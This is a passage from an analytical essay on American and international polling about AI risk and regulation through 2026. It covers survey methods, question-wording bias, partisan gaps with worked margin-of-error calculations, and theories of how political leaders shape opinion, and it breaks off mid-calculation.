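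One weakness of probability panels is that few of the people invited join and stay. In October 2026, 5,273 of the 5,959 panel members Pew approached took part, a response rate of 88%. The rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out. Pew's margin of error of 1.5 points accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the other 97% think differently.

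Sample type does not explain the spread in the polls on pace. Opt-in panels produced both 71% and 55%, and the two probability panels fell between them at 63% and 64%.

### Agreement bias and interested sponsors

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or because they have not thought about it. In the survey behind University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, since a technology can do good and harm. But a pollster who had asked only one of the questions could have reported either that most Americans expected harm or that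 most expected benefits, depending on the question.

Advocates often use agree-or-disagree statements. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found its largest majorities this way. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and 82% agreed that companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it. The statements mention no drawbacks, and few people would argue against an off switch.

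However, the institute also had voters choose between policies, which leaves much less room for agreement bias. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Most voters therefore probably do support regulation, though 86% may overstate how many would stick to their answer if regulation meant slower or more expensive products.

Leading questions are another problem. In September 2025, Demand Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) records that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Someone who thinks the chance of such a disaster is one in a million could truthfully say yes, so the result does not measure how worried people are.

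Polls on SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill on large AI models, are the clearest case of rival sponsors getting opposite answers. The AI Policy Institute asked Californians about a law that would require developers to test advanced AI for safety and make them liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions, and about six in ten supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new regulatory agency, could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars and might drive jobs out of the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Few respondents can have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so they were mostly reacting to the description they were given.

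Sponsors do not always get higher numbers than neutral pollsters, though. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Quinnipiac, a neutral pollster, got 77% a year later from a question with a similar condition, though its figure includes people who only wanted companies to slow down. In September 2026, a poll commissioned for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat, found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, a lower figure than any in the table.

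Advocates can introduce a bigger distortion when they summarise polls for politicians. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told lawmakers in April that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Five months later, only 12% of adults in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop developing AI, even temporarily. Most people want slower development or more rules, which is different from opposing the technology.

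### How worry has changed since 2021

To measure change, a pollster has to keep asking the same question. The longest useful series comes from Pew, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives these results.

| Year | More excited | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned |
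|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and the start of August 2023 and has barely moved since. A change in the question's wording cannot explain the jump. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026), but Pew had dropped that description by December 2022.

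The timing fits both sides of the dispute. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Over the next eight months people discovered what chatbots could do, but they also heard about the pause letter, Altman's testimony and the statement on extinction. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to Pew, so many of the newly worried had probably formed their opinion from the news or from other people. This is some evidence that prominent warnings drove the concern, but it doesn't show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to reports of the technology itself.

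The following years fit that theory less well. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in February 2026. Company leaders and campaigners issued many more warnings in those years, yet the share who were more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52%. Either the warnings had little further effect or the question is too coarse to detect it, since a person who goes from slightly to extremely worried gives Pew the same answer.

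Other repeated polls suggest that Americans did become more negative about AI in 2026. Gallup found that nearly four in ten thought it did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Both increases came before the Hugging Face breach in July and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

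Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, after those events. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more people were worried about AI moving too fast. The share expecting AI to be bad for the environment and for schools also rose sharply, and young adults drove the rise. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) added that Americans were especially wary of AI's effect on news and on human relationships. The frontier labs' best-known warnings are about losing control of AI, so they are unlikely to have made young people worry about schools and the environment.

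Not every poll shows an autumn increase. In May, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll already said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The figure was the same in October.

### Worry that does not decide votes

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and AI's salience was low before the midterms. The September poll for Bores's organisation asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about, and AI came last on a list of 13 (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The result is easier to believe because Bores had every reason to hope for a better one.

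Four months earlier, 40% of voters in a Fox News poll said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The two results are compatible because almost any serious problem sounds urgent when a pollster asks about it alone, while a list makes voters weigh AI against prices, health care and everything else they care about.

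A low rank may also understate AI's influence, because people can express their worries about it by choosing another issue from the list. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot might pick the economy, and someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might pick the cost of living.

Voters also had little reason to think their vote would change AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing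 too fast*).

Low salience is evidence against a mass movement, since people who rank an issue last are unlikely to march or change their vote over it. It is also evidence against a powerful scare campaign, because raising an issue's salience is usually easier than changing opinions about it. If companies or donors spent three years trying to make AI a top issue for voters, they had not succeeded by September 2026.

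### Which risks people put first

Job losses are the most widely expected harm. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. Nearly as many people expect AI to harm their privacy, with 71% telling Pew in February that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a smaller majority, 53%, thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% thought it would improve it.

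Most of these fears are about everyday life, and they do not extend to every use of AI. The Miami Herald reported that respondents to the Annenberg survey were pessimistic about the economy, household utility costs and mental health, but 57% expected AI to help medical research. People in a general panic would probably not make such distinctions.

Loss of control ranks much higher when pollsters ask what the government should do. Labow reported that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about the same share wanted it to protect American workers. People can want protection from a disaster they think unlikely, as they do when they buy fire insurance, so this result doesn't mean that eight in ten expect machines to escape human control. "Human control" is also a broad phrase, and some respondents may have been thinking of a doctor checking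 a diagnosis or a soldier approving a strike.

Concern about extinction is harder to gauge. Shortly after the pause letter in 2023, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. That is a lot of people for such an extreme idea, but well below the share who now expect job losses. Extinction also doesn't seem to be what people first associate with AI. When Pew asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or something from science fiction.

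The most widespread fears are about jobs and privacy, whereas critics accuse the frontier labs of manufacturing fears about loss of control and extinction. Polls show broad support for precautions against those two risks but give much less information about how many people fear them.

### Opinion in other countries

American polls cannot show whether concern about AI depends on American politics. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries supported regulating AI, most strongly in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

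Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages instead of agreeing with one statement at a time. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and said which one in each pair they preferred. Each proposal specified whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. The combinations varied from pair to pair, so if proposals aimed at safety win more often across all of them, the aim itself must be making the difference.

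Proposals aimed at safety won more often, by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% to 44%). This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features, and it was similar for proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The preference is clear but modest compared with the 80% majorities in agree-or-disagree polls, which suggests that many people would give up some safety for other things they want.

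The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the result was too uncertain to distinguish from no preference. American respondents also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Dynata, the survey company, filled quotas for age, gender and education in each country, so these samples have the same weakness as other quota samples.

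Two results bear on who might be behind the concern. People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared most about safety. Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else did. If worry about AI had spread down from the top of society, one would expect these respondents to have the stronger preference. But well-paid professionals are a much larger group than the executives and donors whom critics have in mind.

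Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation, but an earlier German survey did find a link with voting intention. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, using a statistical model that maps which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on how people intended to vote and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The Germans were judging a real proposal that their politicians were debating, whereas the conjoint experiment used imaginary proposals with no party attached. People may be more likely to agree across political lines when they are not considering a specific bill.

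## Measuring the gap between the parties

Until 2025, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. In 2021, 31% of Democrats told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share of Republicans was about 15 points higher. In 2023, 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said so. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

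Concern among all adults barely changed between 2023 and 2025 because it rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans. The parties may have been level in June 2025 because they had settled on the same view, or because they were passing each other on the way to a gap in the opposite direction. *Appendix* (Park, 2026) breaks down Pew's October 2026 results by age but not by party, so it can't be used to decide between these explanations. Other pollsters' 2026 figures by party mostly support the second.

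### The gap on pace in 2026

Hendrix collected results from four pollsters that asked about the pace of AI in 2026 and reported answers by party. The partisan gap in the last column is the percentage of Democrats minus the percentage of Republicans.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | AI use is moving too quickly | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
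| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 points |

Democrats were the more worried party in all four polls, the reverse of Pew's results in 2021 and 2023. But most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast whenever pollsters asked them to judge its pace. Only CBS, which asked what companies should do, found a majority of Republicans on the other side.

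In YouGov's two polls, Democrats and Republicans were both less likely to support a slowdown than to say AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was 14 points for Democrats and 18 for Republicans. Fewer Republicans than Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, so a similar gap put Republican support for a slowdown below half.

Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in all three polls that reported them separately. In the Economist's poll, they were 8 points below Democrats and 15 above Republicans. In a survey from February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Worry about AI therefore extends beyond Democrats. Republicans differ from the other two groups, but they are divided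 rather than unworried.

### The margin of error of a gap

A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage from the full sample. The margin for a gap between two parties is much larger, because each party is only part of the sample and each party's percentage has sampling error. AP-NORC's 22-point gap can be used to illustrate the calculation.

AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults, including 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, and published a margin of 2.9 points for the whole sample. If AP-NORC had drawn a simple random sample and left the answers unweighted, the margin would have been smaller:

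1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140) = 2.12 points

The 0.5s stand for an evenly divided answer, which gives the largest possible margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The published margin is 1.37 times as large (2.9 ÷ 2.12), mainly because weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others'. Squaring 1.37 gives the design effect, about 1.87, so AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews are about as informative as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

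The next step is to find the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, for each party. Multiplying by 1.37 allows for the design effect:

- Democrats: 1.37 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 1,066) = 1.79 points
- Republicans: 1.37 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 669) = 2.64 points

The Democrats and Republicans are different people, so an error in one figure does not make an error in the other more likely. Statisticians combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root:

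√(1.79² + 2.64²) = 3.19 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the true gap in September was probably between 16 and 28 points. This calculation assumes that the design effect is the same in both parties, which is not quite right, but the assumption makes little difference. Combining AP-NORC's published margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans in the same way gives 6.4 points.

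Chance alone could hardly produce a 22-point gap, but it could easily produce one of 4 or 5 points. In Gallup's data on the American workforce, Bloom and Makridis found that a 4.2-point gap on expected job loss had appeared by early 2026. A poll the size of AP-NORC's could not reliably detect a gap that small, so finding no gap in such a poll would not show that the parties agree.

### Why the January and autumn gaps are hard to compare

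The gap was 10 points in January and at least 22 in the autumn, but some of that difference may come from the wording of the questions, because no pollster in the table asked the same question at both times. Fox News asked about the "use" of AI and AP-NORC about its development. A parent might think schools are adopting chatbots too quickly without having any opinion on how fast OpenAI builds new models. If Democrats and Republicans differ more about development than about use, the gap would be larger in AP-NORC's poll even if nobody had changed their mind since January.

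The polls also differ in whom they surveyed and how they grouped people by party. Fox News polled registered voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults. AP-NORC counted independents who lean towards a party with that party, while the Economist's and CBS's tables list independents separately. Leaners tend to be less partisan than people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans, so counting them with the parties probably makes the gap smaller.

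Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If about 430 of the 1,005 voters in the Fox News poll came from each party, the margin of error on its 10-point gap was about 6.5 points. That gap differs from AP-NORC's by 12 points, with a combined margin of error of about 9. Even if the questions and populations had been identical, the gap could have grown by as little as 3 points or as much as 21.

Still, the gap probably widened. The three autumn polls each used a different question, one of them about a remedy, yet their gaps were all between 22 and 27 points. If wording alone could easily move the gap by 12 points, the autumn gaps would probably vary more.

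It is less clear which party moved. Republicans were at 54% in both the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, while Democrats were at 64% in January and 76% in September. If the two polls are comparable, the gap grew because Democrats became more worried and Republicans did not. But the same differences in wording could hide a change among Republicans, for instance after Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September.

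### Questions that pollsters repeated

Questions that a pollster has asked more than once give better evidence. In August 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The questionnaire results show that the wording was the same both times (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table gives the percentage of each party with little or no confidence, from the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

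| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 points |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 points |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 point |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 points |

The gap between the parties on government swung by 29 points in eighteen months. Most of that swing probably came from Trump replacing Biden between the two surveys and has little to do with AI. Democrats tend to lose confidence in the government, and Republicans to gain it, when a Republican becomes president.

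The answers about companies are more revealing because companies, unlike the government, did not change leadership in an election. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans distrusted companies almost equally, but by early 2026 Democrats were 12 points more distrustful. As with Pew's question about daily life, the parties moved in opposite directions while the national average stayed the same, at 59%. Even so, most Republicans had little or no confidence in either the companies or the government.

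Americans' views of particular companies also became more partisan. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

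Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of just 1 point. It also had a much better reputation overall, ranking 15th to OpenAI's 68th. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The scores show no sign that this won over Democrats while putting off Republicans. Sacks's charge that Anthropic spreads fear for its own benefit had not, by then, turned Republicans against the company any more than Democrats. But a reputation score covers much more than safety, and someone can admire a company without believing its warnings.

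### Shared aims and disputed means

Democrats and Republicans want many of the same things from AI policy. AP-NORC asked how important various aims should be to the government, and Labow reported that similar shares of both parties rated keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting technological innovation as extremely or very important.

The parties can agree on how much priority to give an issue without strongly supporting it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults gave a high priority to human control and to workers, but only about half did so for innovation. Large majorities in each party prioritized human control and workers, while innovation divided both parties about equally.

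On jobs, people can share an aim without feeling equally threatened. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The gap was smaller in the Axios Harris poll, where 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Many Republicans who do not fear for their own jobs apparently still want the government to protect other people's.

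The parties differ more about what the government should weigh against these aims. Fortune reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give a high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats gave a higher priority to limiting environmental harm. A proposal to slow AI down would affect all three priorities. Supporters can present it as a way to keep AI under human control, which both parties want, while opponents can argue that it would help China, which worries Republicans more.

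The parties seem to disagree about China because Republicans attach more importance to the contest itself, not because the parties hold different beliefs about who is winning. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, while 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans thought the United States was ahead. If people wanted to compete because they feared falling behind, Democrats should be keener to compete than Republicans.

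The AP-NORC gap on China probably overstates how willing Republicans are to give up regulation to stay ahead. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research made voters choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China, and reported the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more of them favoured it than opposed it, even at the risk of losing the lead.

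The parties disagree more sharply about who should make the rules. In May, Fox News found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act on its own. Pew had found a similar difference in March 2025. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the European Union. Most people in both parties distrusted China to regulate AI, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats.

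These differences make it harder to write a bill than the polls on human control suggest, because voters in both parties could want that control and still reject the same bill for opposite reasons. Democrats favor regulation more than Republicans do, but in February 2026 nearly three-quarters of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government that would carry it out. A bill giving a federal agency wide discretion might worry them as long as Trump appoints its head. Republicans would resist a bill that relied on an international body.

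### How AI compares with a fully polarised issue

An issue is fully polarised when large majorities of the two parties are on opposite sides. Immigration under Trump comes close. Fox News (2026) polled 1,211 registered voters from 11 to 14 September and found that 82% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats approved of his handling of it. This 74-point gap is the same as for his performance as president. On that question, 79% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved.

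The autumn gaps on the pace of AI were about a third the size of the gap on immigration. For AI to be as polarised, about eight in ten Democrats and fewer than one in ten Republicans would have to say that it was moving too fast. In the Economist's October poll, about eight in ten Democrats said this, but so did 59% of Republicans.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much less partisan AI is than immigration, because the questions about immigration mention Trump and the questions about the pace of AI do not. People often answer questions about a politician according to whether they like him or her. The Annenberg survey allows a fairer comparison because it named the same two politicians for every issue. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and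 8% of Republicans said that Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap of the eight, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points larger, at 75 or 76.

When a question names party leaders, AI looks almost as partisan as any other issue. Trump's ratings fit this pattern. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, the same share that approved of his performance overall. Many people may have no particular opinion of his AI policy and simply answer with their opinion of him.

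In the Annenberg results, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris and Trump would have done about the same job on AI regulation. Only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said so about immigration. A sizeable minority in each party did not yet see AI as an issue that separated Democratic from Republican government.

Neither party had convinced the public that it would handle AI better. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked adults in October which party they trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. This was the highest figure for "neither" on any issue. Corruption in government came next with 41%, and immigration had 24%. AP-NORC's results from two weeks earlier were similar, with 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% for neither.

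The Democrats' 7-point lead on AI was much smaller than their 23-point lead on healthcare, an issue they have campaigned on for decades. They had begun to campaign on AI too. Hendrix, citing the Washington Post, noted that they attacked the Trump administration during the midterms for resisting regulation. If voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, Republicans who now favour it will have a reason to reconsider.

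## Testing whether leaders and campaigns create the concern

If Republican voters turned against AI regulation, their leaders might have persuaded them or might have followed them. A single poll showing that voters and leaders agreed could not tell us which group moved first. Political scientists have often found that leaders moved first on other issues, from Social Security to climate change. The charge that interested parties create public concern about AI is true only if company heads or campaigners led the public in a similar way.

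### How opinions spread from leaders to voters

Much of the research on this question starts from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues. According to Cambridge University Press's description of the book, they form an answer when asked, using the ideas most on their minds, and political leaders have a large influence on which ideas those are. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that influences people in this way.

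Zaller called his model receive-accept-sample. People receive a political message only if they pay enough attention to come across it and understand it. They then accept or resist it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, explains that people resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When someone asks for their opinion, they sample by averaging the considerations that are easiest to recall at that moment, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A voter who read yesterday about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide may therefore sound more worried than last week without having changed any underlying belief.

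A message has to be both received and accepted to change an opinion, so the chances multiply:

chance of changing an opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose a voter who ignores politics has a 10% chance of hearing a warning about AI and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do. A voter who follows politics obsessively has a 90% chance of hearing it and a 10% chance of accepting it if they do. Each has a 9% chance of being persuaded, while a moderately interested voter with a 50% chance at each step has a 25% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people with a moderate interest in politics are often the easiest to persuade.

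The model also predicts different patterns of opinion depending on whether leaders agree. Zaller found that in 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the Vietnam War, support was highest among the most attentive Americans, both liberal and conservative. Once leaders divided, attentive liberals turned against the war while attentive conservatives kept supporting it.

Early opinion on AI resembled opinion in 1964. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Local officials follow politics more closely than most people, and national leaders had not yet divided over AI by party. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the parties may not actually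 have converged. The officials' expectations of what AI would do hardly changed, so they seem to have picked up the idea of regulating AI without becoming more afraid of it.

By autumn 2026 national leaders had divided over AI. If voters were following them, Democrats and Republicans who pay close attention to AI news should be further apart than those who ignore it. Pollsters could check this by grouping each party's voters according to how much they have heard about AI. If the gap between the parties were just as wide among people who had heard nothing, leaders would be an unlikely cause.

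Zaller later maintained, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that the model was sound but admitted that the book had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Fear of losing one's job is probably one of these, but an opinion on who should audit an AI model probably isn't, because few people had one before politicians started arguing about it. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, cites earlier research suggesting that cues work best when an issue is complex or when people know little about it.

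### Choosing the party before the policy

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) made the strongest case that voters take their policy views from politicians. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As the campaign went on, people's views of the proposal matched their votes more closely. Lenz compared surveys that had interviewed the same people several times and found that this was mostly because people had learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred, rather than because they had chosen a candidate based on the issue.

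Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested the same idea in an experiment published in 2019. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so they could truthfully tell some respondents that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. A control group judged the policies without hearing about Trump. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. So were people who called themselves conservatives, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ideology comes first.

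An equivalent experiment on AI would describe the same regulation to everybody, but tell random groups that Trump supported it, that he opposed it, or nothing about him. The closest studies of AI don't do this. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Green supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour moderating what AI systems produce. It describes this pattern as consistent with party cues, since the parties' leaders express views similar to their supporters'. The pattern is equally consistent with people joining a party because they already shared its values. Lenz needed panel surveys to distinguish between these two explanations.

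The British research institute NatCen cites American evidence that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. General distrust of regulation could explain that combination without a cue from anyone. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. A party leader's name could still matter more, because few people are as loyal to scientists or journalists as many Republicans are to Trump.

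### Climate change as a precedent

Climate change is the best-studied case of a technical danger that became a partisan issue. As with the most extreme AI risks, the danger lies partly in the future, most people know about it through the news, and rich companies have a stake in the response.

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied why American concern about climate change rose and fell from 2002 to 2010. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern, then tested possible explanations for its changes, including extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, the economy and the behaviour of politicians.

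Politicians' behaviour and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued more statements on the issue, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills or the economy was weak. Media coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians' behaviour and the economy. Extreme weather had no measurable effect on national opinion, and publishing more scientific information had very little.

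Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later studied which party's cues people encountered in news coverage of climate change. They found that Democrats' messages were more common than Republicans', and that Republican voters grew more sceptical in response to the Democrats' messages. Apparently, people can react to leaders they dislike by moving the other way. The more usual explanation is that Republican leaders and their allies in industry taught Republican voters to doubt climate science.

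Both studies rely mostly on trends over time, so something else that changed in the same years could explain part of the results. AI also differs from climate change in that a recession makes climate policy look like a luxury but could make people more worried about AI, since many would blame AI for job losses.

Still, the climate precedent is a reason to doubt that concern about AI will stay bipartisan. If Republicans respond to AI as they did to climate change, Democratic campaigning on AI safety could turn them against it even if Trump said nothing. The precedent also undermines a simple version of the charge against the labs, that their leaders create public concern by issuing warnings. Politicians moved opinion on climate change, while experts' published warnings had little effect by themselves, so a lab leader who wanted to frighten the whole country would probably need politicians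 to take up the message.

### The Republican swing of autumn 2026

Navigator Research, a polling project advised by progressive strategists, asked Americans three times in ten months whether they had a favourable view of AI. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. The December figures come from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which also covers the other two polls.

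| Favourable – unfavourable (net) | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 49% favourable | 42–51 (−9) | 46–45 (+1) |
| Republicans | 55–38 (+17) | 47–48 (−1) | 54–39 (+15) |
| Men aged 55 and over | 49–39 (+10) | 41–51 (−10) | 52–40 (+12) |

Republicans' view of AI fell sharply by September, then recovered almost completely within a month. In between, Trump gave them some strong cues. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". At his White House summit with technology executives at the end of the month, he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Navigator's October poll began two days after the summit.

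The timing fits a Trump cue, and so does the fact that Republicans recovered more than the public as a whole. A cue could have produced the swing even though 59% of Americans told Navigator Research they had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order, because few people needed to change their minds. Each 1% of Republicans who switched from unfavourable to favourable would raise the net figure by two points, so about 8% could have produced a 16-point rise. If Republicans were as likely as everyone else to have heard about the summit, only one in five of those who had would have needed to switch.

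Another explanation is that September's news frightened people and the fright wore off. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei had called for slower development. Zaller's model predicts such a temporary effect, because people recall bad news most easily while it is fresh. A fading shock should affect everybody's answers, whereas a Trump cue should mainly affect those of Republicans.

Navigator's figures allow a rough test. If Republicans made up 40% of each sample, favourable views among everyone else went from about 45% in December to 39% in September and 41% in October. That fall was about as large as the one among Republicans, but the recovery was only 2 points, compared with 7 for Republicans. A shock that hit both groups, followed by reassurance from Trump that only Republicans accepted, would explain this well. The test isn't conclusive, because Navigator's published comparison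 gives only the month of the September poll, and if the interviews took place after 14 September, Trump's first dismissal had not prevented the fall.

Chance is a more serious rival than it may look. The October report does not give a sample size, but the December poll interviewed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel. If both autumn polls did the same and 400 of the voters were Republicans, the standard errors of the Republican net figures were:

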